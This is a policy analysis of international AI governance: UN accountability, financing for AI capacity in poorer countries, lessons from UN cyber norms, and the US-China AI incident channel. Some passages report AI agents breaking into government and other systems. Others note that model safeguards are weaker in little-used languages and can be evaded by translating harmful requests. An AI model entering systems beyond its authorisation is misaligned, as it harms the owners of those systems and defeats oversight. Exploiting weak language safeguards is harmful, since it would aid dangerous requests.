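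The UN's rules for itself are about as good as the ones it recommends to states, but its accountability is weaker than states'. UN organisations are generally immune from national courts under a 1946 convention. Dutch welfare claimants could get a judge to stop the SyRI system, but a Rohingya refugee has no comparable way to challenge UNHCR. The UN's internal auditors and its Joint Inspection Unit can criticise an agency, but they can't order it to compensate anyone. There are good reasons for the immunity, since a hostile government could otherwise use its courts to obstruct aid. UN organisations could keep their immunity but publish an impact assessment for every AI system that affects individuals, and let an independent panel hear complaints. Governments would then find it harder to dismiss the UN's advice on AI on the grounds that the UN doesn't follow it.

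## Money and skills for countries without AI industries

African researchers and developers who want to train AI models on local languages have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the processors that most AI systems run on, while large technology companies use millions, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026). The European Union, though rich, has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The United States and China have most of the rest, which leaves about 5 per cent for some 160 other countries.

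Tanner and colleagues note that 2.2 billion people are still not even online. Nobody seems to keep a reliable worldwide count of people trained in AI, but the number of national AI strategies gives a rough idea of how many governments have the staff to plan. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no strategy. Guterres cited both figures, from Stanford University, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

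A country can have access to AI and still have little control over it. A nurse in Senegal needs only a phone and a connection to ask a chatbot about a patient's symptoms. Adapting the model to Wolof requires someone to collect text and recordings and pay for engineers and computing time. The health ministry needs people who can test the model, and the legal power to stop its use, to decide whether clinics should use it.

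The Scientific Panel examined these needs in a November 2026 brief, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can get around safety protections more easily. A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore fail them in Wolof. The panel pointed to tests developed with native speakers as a way for countries to find such problems. It also found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, because narrower tools for health and farming have already brought documented gains.

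### How the fund would work

In his July 2025 plan for the global fund that the Advisory Body proposed, Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Countries at tier 0 have few experts, little usable data and unreliable electricity and internet connections, while those at tier 4 develop their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0. Each country would get a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning some computing power, trained people, local data, existing models to adapt and a national strategy.

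Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years, and he later made the higher figure his target. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million. That might pay for a small computing centre and several years of training, but it would not repair a national power grid.

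Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and development banks could add loans. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. The five largest American technology companies had combined revenue of roughly $2 trillion in 2025. If all five donated that share of their revenue, they would give between $200 million and $1 billion a year.

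Guterres cited as a model an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That is less than the AI fund's target, even though passengers have to pay the charge in countries that impose it.

Another option is to borrow against future aid. Donor governments would make binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the fund would spend money raised from bonds sold against those promises. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding this way in the scheme's first five years. But a vaccine can protect a child for decades, whereas AI chips are out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying for machines nobody uses. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI. It would still have to find the money, and its finance minister might prefer to spend it on schools.

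A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund's decisions. Independent experts would assess the proposals, and smaller donors and civil society would have an advisory group. Guterres wanted to avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but he did not specify how many seats donors and recipients would have. The Group of 77 would probably care most about that detail.

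The fund would give mostly cash. It could tie payments to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A separate matching service would handle in-kind donations, such as computing credits, data and training, which countries would request based on their own plans.

Results are harder to measure in AI than in malaria control, where officials can count cases and deaths. Guterres praised a German training course for officials because over 87 per cent of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But one official can't implement a national strategy alone, and several graduates may come from the same ministry, so it is unclear what the figure measures. A fund that paid for such results could end up financing many strategies that lead to few working systems.

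### What donors have promised and paid

The fund still doesn't exist, and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to it. In late November 2026, the UN's news service described it as something Guterres "has proposed" (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, carried by allAfrica, 2026). The UN's page tracking the Global Digital Compact nevertheless lists the work on financing as "completed", because the only milestone was the delivery of Guterres's plan.

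The fund's $3 billion target is small by the industry's standards. Amazon said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, much of it in data centres. At that rate it would spend $3 billion in under six days. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will cost about $27 billion, nine times the fund's target. Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that $3 billion was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the very largest companies, such as Amazon and Alphabet. Companies could therefore afford the fund, but that doesn't give them a reason to pay for it.

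The UN's network of training centres has made more progress, opening in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, including Brazil, Germany, India, Kenya and the African Union. They plan to develop courses together and make open computing and data easier to use. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, one of its centres organised the network with partners from Senegal and India and led work on its temporary secretariat and rules. The university names no American institution among those that signed in Geneva. If the United States stays out, Chinese institutions will have more influence over what officials in poorer countries learn about governing AI.

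China's own offer of 5,000 training places over five years is useful but modest, at seven or eight places a year for each country in the Group of 77. The United States offers less training than China and more trade. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for three American grants of between $1 million and $50 million under Pax Silica. The grants would pay for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

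In April 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. According to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026), the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting another scheme in five countries but are still trying to raise money for it. Guterres warned in 2025 that sponsors had announced several AI funds without making clear where the money would come from. He also calculated that even if the $60 billion fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

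Companies have promised far more money than governments. Microsoft said in February 2026 that it was on course to invest $50 billion in the developing world by the end of the decade. Its president, Brad Smith, told a UN summit in Barbados in November that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but should still spread faster in developing countries. Most of the promised money is commercial investment, which goes where customers can pay. Countries at tier 0 find it very hard to attract private money, so Microsoft's investment is a poor substitute for the fund.

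### Access in return for safety

Some researchers want to combine help for poorer countries with safety rules for everyone. Camelli and de Mooij proposed that governments negotiate one framework with common methods for evaluating frontier models, fairer access to AI, and a voluntary fund or credit scheme. Participants at the Barbados summit similarly wanted both an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

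The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on an exchange of this kind, but it depended on several conditions that AI meets only in part. First, the countries seeking access had something valuable to give up. Sweden and West Germany could probably have built nuclear weapons in the 1960s, so their promise not to mattered. Ghana can't build a frontier model, so its promise not to would be worth little. But it could promise to report serious incidents and to refuse to host developers trying to escape stricter rules elsewhere. The second promise would become much more valuable if the United States and China ever restricted their own companies.

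The suppliers also have to want a deal. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. China is more willing to share technology but has not offered to let foreign inspectors examine its developers.

Europe is an obvious potential source of money, but it disagrees with many developing countries about the UN's role. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Developing countries, the potential recipients, were also divided. Their bloc, the Group of 77, has 133 voting members, so at least 54 of them did not vote for the draft.

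Suppliers must then be able to cut off a country that breaks the rules. They can stop selling it chips or block its access to models that run on their own computers, much as nuclear suppliers can withhold the new fuel a reactor needs. But they can't take back an open model that people have already downloaded. Providing computing power would therefore give suppliers more leverage than providing open models.

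Verification is another weak point, because governments have no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure uranium. Checking whether recipient countries had kept their promises, such as passing a law or reporting an incident, would be easier than checking whether an American or Chinese company had tested its model properly, so the poorer side of the bargain would face closer scrutiny.

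Developing countries also have reason to doubt that powerful states would keep their promises. Under the nuclear treaty, the states with nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament, and many other states complain that they have not done so. An AI fund with no money in it is unlikely to reassure developing countries. Guterres asked in July for "locked-in" access. A bargain would be more credible if donors paid first.

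An exchange in which companies accept safety conditions to win customers looks more realistic. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that a buyer's power to shut off a model "has to be a condition of the sale". At the same event, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to enter markets. allAfrica reported that eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call by then.

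Developing countries are markets for AI developers, and they can set conditions on sales without Washington's consent. Barbados is too small to have much influence alone, because a developer could stop selling there. A large group of countries with the same conditions would be harder to ignore. Ayalew and colleagues, writing in EJIL: Talk!, similarly link universal access to governments' ability to set conditions on it. Governments would need skilled regulators to enforce those conditions, and the fund could help train them.

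### Scarce aid, dependence and dangerous uses

Donors are already cutting aid, and AI would compete with vaccines and schools for what remains. Governments estimated in 2025 that the world falls $4 trillion a year short of the money needed for its development goals (United Nations, 2025). Guterres argued in his financing plan that cutting investment in AI now would be "short-sighted" and that better-equipped countries would become new markets. The prospect of new markets may persuade a company that hopes to sell to those countries, but it is less convincing to a health minister who is losing clinics. The case is stronger for training and testing than for data centres, because a ministry with a few good testers can avoid buying software that doesn't work.

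Help from companies can also create dependence. Many countries have to choose between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Under Guterres's plan, companies could offer cheap services in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". When free credits run out, a government that has built its services around one company's tools may not be able to afford to switch.

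Chatham House suggests that countries pool their computing power and expertise. Brazil's AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Pooling would reduce dependence on the companies that rent out computing power, but the partners would still buy most of their chips from a few suppliers, under American export rules. Open models offer more protection because no supplier can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own machines, though the country needs engineers to maintain it.

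Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. The fund would add little to the most extreme dangers. A small national computing centre can't train a frontier model. Someone could use the centre to strip the safeguards from an open model, but they could already do that on rented computers. A more likely harm is that a government buys a bad system for its hospitals or police because aid made it cheap.

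Better testing in poorer countries could also make rich ones safer. If a model's protections are weaker in a little-used language, someone anywhere who wants help making a weapon can translate the request into that language. Native speakers are best placed to find the weakness, but many of them live in countries that can't yet afford to test AI models.

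## What cyber diplomacy and the Internet Governance Forum show

The UN's two AI bodies are too new to have much of a record, but governments have about twenty years of experience with similar processes. Since 2004 they have negotiated over how states should behave in cyberspace. Since 2006 they have also met companies, engineers and campaigners every year at the Internet Governance Forum, which has no power to negotiate. The cyber talks are a rough guide to what could happen if governments start negotiating AI rules. If they don't, the Global Dialogue could become something like the Forum.

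### Eleven norms from twenty states

Russia raised information security in the General Assembly's First Committee in 1998 because it was wary of American plans for information warfare, according to Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience*. The Assembly responded by setting up a series of small expert groups, which could issue reports only by consensus.

The most productive group finished in 2015, when experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 voluntary norms. The group included China, Russia and the United States, but also Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan, according to Savage, in *2015 GGE Norms*. The Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report. Three of the norms show how specific the experts were:

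- States "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" that involve information and communications technology (ICT).
- A state should not carry out or "knowingly support" ICT activity that breaches its duties under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its service to the public.
- States should "respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure is under cyberattack.

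The first two are in Kastelic (2026), *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, and the third is in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021).

The norm on infrastructure has a large loophole because it covers only activity that international law already forbids. A government at war could argue that a power station was a lawful target. Even so, the norm is easier to apply than the Assembly's calls for "trustworthy" AI, since anyone can tell when the power fails.

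The next group had 25 members and tried to settle how international law applies to cyberattacks. Markoff (2017), the American expert, said in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* that she had wanted clear statements on self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures (steps a state may take against another that has wronged it). Russia, China and Cuba objected, according to *Back to Square One?* from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research centre in Estonia. Opponents feared that applying the right of self-defence would turn cyberspace into a place of endless conflict. The group ended without a report.

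*The Year in Review*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two explanations for the experts' failure to agree on a report. One is that Cuba held out after they had agreed on about 95 per cent of the text. The other is that the two sides were too far apart for any deal. If the first is right, a single government stopped a nearly finished report, so one member can block a small group that needs consensus just as it can a large one.

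### Groups open to every state

In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to any state, and the United States proposed another expert group. The First Committee approved the Russian draft by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups*. The American delegate objected that Russia's draft imposed norms many states could not accept, and the Russian delegate called the American draft a product of "extremely narrow interests of Western countries". But at least 55 states must have voted for both, including Indonesia and Singapore, whose delegates said the two groups could work side by side.

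In March 2021 all UN members endorsed the 11 norms through the open group, and two months later the experts issued guidance on how to carry them out. A second open group met from 2021 to 2025. Kastelic found that delegations spoke about norms more than 800 times without agreeing on any new ones. Bangladesh and South Africa were among the countries that wanted norms on AI. The main dispute was between governments such as Britain and Japan, which wanted to carry out the existing norms, and governments such as Russia and Iran, which wanted binding rules.

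The second open group set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. On 11 July 2025, it also agreed to create the UN's first permanent body on cybersecurity (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*).

This Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026, after an earlier meeting had ended without an agreed agenda, Digital Watch reported. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, it will work in five-year cycles, each ending with a review of how the Mechanism works, not of whether it should continue. That makes it more secure than the Global Dialogue, but it also removes the deadline that used to push diplomats to agree. Russia was already pressing for binding agreements again in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the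 Russian association NAIIS.

Governments have also shut out much of the expertise they need. Any state can block an outside organisation from the talks without giving a reason, and states blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of these organisations run networks or study attacks. If the AI consultations turn into negotiations, some governments may well ask for the same rule.

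Egriselda López, who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, also chairs the Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct saw this as an opportunity to connect the two. The Dialogue has since changed co-chairs, so any connection will have to be made another way.

### Small and universal groups compared

| Group | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2004–05 | 15 | No report |
| Experts, 2009–10 | 15 | Called for talks on norms |
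| Experts, 2012–13 | 15 | Agreed that international law applies |
| Experts, 2014–15 | 20 | Wrote the 11 norms |
| Experts, 2016–17 | 25 | No report |
| Experts, 2019–21 | 25 | Explained how to apply each norm |
| Open group, 2019–21 | All | Endorsed the norms |
| Open group, 2021–25 | All | Created a contact directory and a permanent body, but no new norm |

The small groups wrote all 11 norms, and the open groups have added none. This is the closest thing to a test of how size affects UN talks on technology, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Two of the six expert groups failed, one with 15 members and one with 25, while another group of 25 succeeded. The small groups also went first, so they could agree on the easier points, and the open groups inherited the disputes. Relations between Russia and the West were much worse after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which would have made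 agreement harder for a group of any size.

The open groups were better at getting governments to accept rules they had not written. Kastelic found no state on record explicitly opposing the norms. But even after the 2021 endorsement, Cuba and Iran complained that the 2015 process had not been inclusive enough, so approving a finished text evidently doesn't satisfy everyone who was left out of the drafting.

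The 20 states in the 2015 expert group were not all leading cyber powers either. When the Assembly requested the last such group, it asked for "equitable geographical distribution" (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2021). The record therefore supports having a small but mixed group draft the text and every state endorse it later. It provides much less evidence about talks confined to the countries that host frontier developers.

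### Whether governments keep to the norms

Researchers know more about what governments have done to carry out the norms than about what governments have refrained from doing. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) identified 55 EU activities that match the norms, such as laws on protecting infrastructure. Few of them mention the UN, and Pawlak counted measures regardless of motive, so the EU might have adopted most of them without the norms. He also found that the EU had put duties to act into practice more readily than prohibitions.

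Prohibitions matter most for governments that have their own hackers. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) concluded that it "remains unclear" how far states with advanced offensive programmes try to comply even with binding law. ICT4Peace's *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour* suggests that some foreign ministries may endorse the norms while their countries' military or intelligence units break them.

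An apparent breach occurred in Poland on 29 and 30 December 2025, when hackers attacked two combined heat and power plants and a system for managing wind and solar power, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*. The attack failed, but the British government later said it could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in midwinter.

Polish leaders quickly blamed Russia for the attack, and Russia had not responded by mid-January, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland accuses Russia of launching major cyberattack on energy grid* (2026). Investigators agreed that the traces led to Russia but disagreed about which group was responsible. European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks* reported that Polish analysts found links to Dragonfly, a group tied to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security company ESET suspected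 Sandworm, which is tied to Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

In July 2026, more than six months after the attack, the EU and Britain blamed the FSB's Centre 16 and announced their first joint cyber sanctions. The EU listed nine people and four entities, and Britain added 24 names, according to Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026). In the EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU also told Russia to respect the UN norms. But the British list is mostly GRU officers, alleged cybercriminals and staff of a media company. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* identifies nobody on it as an officer of Centre 16.

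Poland's defences kept the heating on, and other governments imposed the penalty. The norm provided a standard that Russia had accepted and its accusers could cite. The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official* reported an American official's argument in early 2024 that the norms were serving their purpose even though attacks continued. That argument is fair if the purpose is to make joint responses easier, though few governments need a UN text to recognise that cutting off heat in December is wrong.

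### A forum that cannot decide

Governments created the Internet Governance Forum in 2005 because they could not agree on who should run the internet. At the time, the American government oversaw ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted governments to share control. At the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis, they settled for a yearly forum that could discuss any issue but had no supervisory powers.

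Critics complain that the Forum only talks. Governments partly conceded the point in December 2025 in resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which praised the Forum's progress but called for continued work towards "more substantive outcomes that can achieve greater impact". According to Global Partners Digital (2025), members of the Group of 77 had a related complaint, that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made decisions affecting developing ones.

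Defenders of the Forum reply that its discussions shape decisions elsewhere. The best candidate is the end of American oversight of ICANN, which manages the domain name system, in October 2016. Control of that system was not a main theme at the first Forum, in Athens in 2006, but it became one in Rio de Janeiro the next year. The Forum probably helped by keeping the subject open, but Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013 put far more pressure on Washington. The evidence that the idea of such a forum has spread is better. The Assembly counts more than 170 national, regional and youth versions, and most member states have one.

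After two temporary renewals, resolution 80/173 made the Forum permanent. The Assembly promised the Forum's secretariat "appropriate staffing and resources" and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. Negotiators had also discussed a separate segment for governments, which raised fears that the Forum would become less open. They settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called the outcome a "significant victory" for the Forum's supporters, including the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet.

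The Forum has probably lasted because nobody sees it as a threat, an advantage the Global Dialogue shares. But lasting a long time doesn't prove that a forum has influence. Many Forum attendees run networks or write technical standards, so they can act on what they hear without waiting for a treaty. The Global Dialogue could work similarly only if frontier developers attend and have some reason to change what they do.

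### How AI differs

Cyber norms mostly commit governments to restraining their own soldiers and spies. Because private companies build frontier AI, a comparable AI norm would mostly commit governments to supervising those companies. Pawlak's finding that the EU carries out duties to act more readily than prohibitions is mildly encouraging, but only a few governments have frontier developers to supervise. The existing norms don't supply such a commitment. In international law, an "internationally wrongful act" is one for which a state is responsible, and an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian database probably didn't qualify.

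AI also changes faster than diplomats have worked so far. Governments took 11 years after forming the first expert group to agree on the 11 norms, and another 11 to open a permanent body. The slower of the Scientific Panel's estimates is that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double about 19 times in 11 years. The cyber norms have stayed relevant because they describe conduct, such as damaging a power station, rather than particular software. Negotiators could write AI norms in the same way, for example by asking any government that learns an AI agent has entered another government's systems to warn that government promptly.

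Breaches of AI rules may be harder to detect than cyberattacks. Poland knew that somebody had attacked it, and investigators had malware and internet addresses to study. When a developer skips a safety test, there is no victim and no evidence outside the company. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but Tanner and colleagues point out that this is voluntary and that the order does not directly mention testing. Most other governments have no such access.

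An agent that breaks into someone else's systems is easier to notice, and its developer may admit responsibility, as OpenAI did after the July break-in.

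## What universal membership gains and costs for frontier risk

The General Assembly has adopted four main texts on civilian AI, and none mentions loss of control or a catastrophe caused by AI. Experts who write in their own names are much blunter. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. The table lists the words in each text that come closest to extreme risk. For the summary of the first Global Dialogue, the words come from a passage quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

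| Text | Who had to approve it | Closest words to catastrophe or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| American-led resolution, March 2024 | All member states | Badly designed or misused AI could "increase the potential risk for accidents" |
| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | All member states | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | All member states | Governments will promote "robust human oversight" |
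| Advisory Body's final report, September 2024 | 39 experts | "Uncontrollable" systems and "superintelligence" might justify an agency |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | All member states | The Scientific Panel will assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" |
| Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | 40 experts | Safeguards "cannot keep pace" |
| Panel's brief on AI agents, September 2026 | 40 experts | "The Risk of Losing Human Control", in the title |
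| Co-chairs' summary, September 2026 | Two ambassadors | "No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" |
| Guterres's speeches, September and November 2026 | Guterres | Runaway AI is one of "three existential threats" and needs "credible and independent oversight" |

Governments attached the Compact to the Pact for the Future, which opens with a passage on "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They were willing to write about catastrophe, but they did not connect those risks with AI.

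Any government can object to wording before a text passes by consensus, and several have reasons to object to wording about catastrophic risk. American officials don't want wording that others could use to justify regulation. A country that wants AI for its clinics may fear that such wording will become an excuse for withholding the technology.

The number of governments only partly explains the caution. The Dialogue's co-chairs needed nobody's approval for their summary and still wrote cautiously, presumably because they wanted governments to come back. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, didn't have that worry, and on the eve of the Dialogue he told UN News that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause "catastrophic harm" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Experts also find it easier to be blunt because they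 don't have to carry out what they write.

### The case for starting with a few states

In 2009 Moisés Naím, a journalist and former Venezuelan trade minister, advised governments to stop seeking agreements among nearly 200 countries and instead bring together the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a problem. He called this "minilateralism". He was writing about trade and climate change, but some AI researchers now make similar proposals. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from AI, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training.

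Supporters of this small-group approach make four claims:

1. Few states create the danger. Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the first Dialogue, told UN News that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries".
2. Bargaining gets harder as more governments join. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while 193 have 18,528 possible pairs.
3. Outsiders cannot undo the deal, because they lack the chips and engineers to build what the insiders have agreed not to build.
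4. The deal can widen later. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that an alert system between the two AI powers "sets a precedent that other countries may follow", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*.

The case for universal membership depends most on the claim about outsiders. If a company can escape a limit by moving its work abroad, the limit protects nobody, even if two governments agreed on it quickly.

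### The case for including everyone

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, but only about a fifth of the world's people. If a frontier system did catastrophic damage, most of the victims would probably live in other countries. Supporters of universal membership argue that those people's governments should have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Washington and Beijing may well accept more risk than other governments would, because their companies would probably receive most of the profits.

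Legitimacy can also speed up the response to an emergency. A host government might need forty others to shut down servers at short notice. Officials are more likely to act promptly if their own government helped write the procedure than if two powers tell them to.

Wide membership would also leave developers fewer countries where they could avoid the rules. In shipping, owners can register a vessel almost anywhere, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage. Owners could easily escape a safety rule that bound only the big shipowning countries. Governments dealt with this partly through nearly universal treaties and partly by letting ports inspect any visiting ship, whatever its flag. AI developers can't relocate as easily as shipowners can re-register, because a large data centre takes years to build, but they can rent computing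 power in another country within days.

Finally, a universal body can collect evidence that no small group has. The agents that caused this year's incidents came from American companies, but the organisations they broke into could have been anywhere. A government with no AI industry may be the first to notice an agent in its systems. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told UN News that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could offer a multilateral solution, but she asked whether its member states would move.

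### Ninety per cent of the computing power

About 75 per cent of that computing power is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China, which supports the claim that only a few states create the danger, at least for now. An agreement that leaves out both countries could cover at most about a tenth of it. Finland and Norway's appeal for testing before release has this weakness, since neither the United States nor China backed it.

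That tenth still matters, because it is two thirds as large as China's share, and everyone agrees that China has to be part of any deal. It is now spread across many countries, so none of them comes close to China. If several of them pooled their machines, or one rich state bought many more, a pact between two countries would become less effective.

Developers also keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in a little over three years. A deal between two states could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably not prevent it. Three years would still be valuable if engineers used them to learn how to control such systems.

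The claim about bargaining depends partly on speed. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, and the first Dialogue, which was for discussion only, opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, about 21 months later. The Panel estimates that the length of software tasks that agents can complete doubled three to five times in that period. If agents could complete a one-hour task at the start, they could complete tasks of 8 to 32 hours by the end.

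But the two AI powers were no faster. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not agree on a way to warn each other of incidents until September 2026, 28 months, or four to seven doublings, later. The talks made no progress for most of that time, and then the agreement came quickly. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the proposal to reporters on 20 September, and the White House announced a deal five days later.

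Two governments can evidently move very fast when both want something, and the General Assembly can't do anything comparable in five days. But limiting talks to two governments doesn't help when one of them isn't interested. Small groups didn't guarantee agreement in the cyber talks either, where two of the six expert groups failed to agree on a report.

Small groups of friendly governments can also neglect their own work. Officials from the G7 countries updated a reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that when the leaders met in Évian the next month, with the heads of several AI companies at lunch, they discussed sharing information on incidents, but their texts did not mention the process the framework belongs to.

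### What the United States and China agreed

The September agreement is the best evidence so far for starting with a few states. During talks in New York, Bessent had proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was sensible, since the two governments would probably still be arguing if they had tried to settle both together.

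President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next round in November, and to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs.

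The United States and China didn't quite agree on what to call the subject. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House wrote "super intelligence" instead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted the new term. But China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference may never matter, but it could if one side later argued that an incident involved only an ordinary model and was therefore outside the agreement.

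In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue would let the two sides exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he expected each to alert the other to serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). American officials have some practices to share. Tanner and colleagues report that the government's testing centre made agreements in May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

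Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. That wording would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a battle already under way. China's foreign ministry said Xi wanted to keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

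These meetings are good evidence that the United States will accept from China what it refuses at the UN. On the day Xi's visit began, Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council against any drift towards global governance. The United States had also stayed away from the UN's talks on military AI in June. Five months later, at least by Bessent's account, its president accepted a principle that many diplomats at those talks would have welcomed.

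Public statements about the September agreement don't specify who will staff the channel, which incidents the two sides must report or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

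If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. But a spy agency would say the same about a deliberate attack, so Chinese officials would want proof, such as the agent's logs. The company or the American government might refuse to hand these over. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that the two countries begin by exchanging nonsensitive technical information. That would build some trust, but the logs from a real break-in would be far more sensitive.

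Neither the United States nor China has agreed to restrain its AI developers. Bessent made no commitment to slow AI down. Trump told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" but would not let regulation put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. In September China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about "risks and benefits", which goes no further than the General Assembly's resolutions, although supporters of the small-group approach expect that fewer parties can agree on more.

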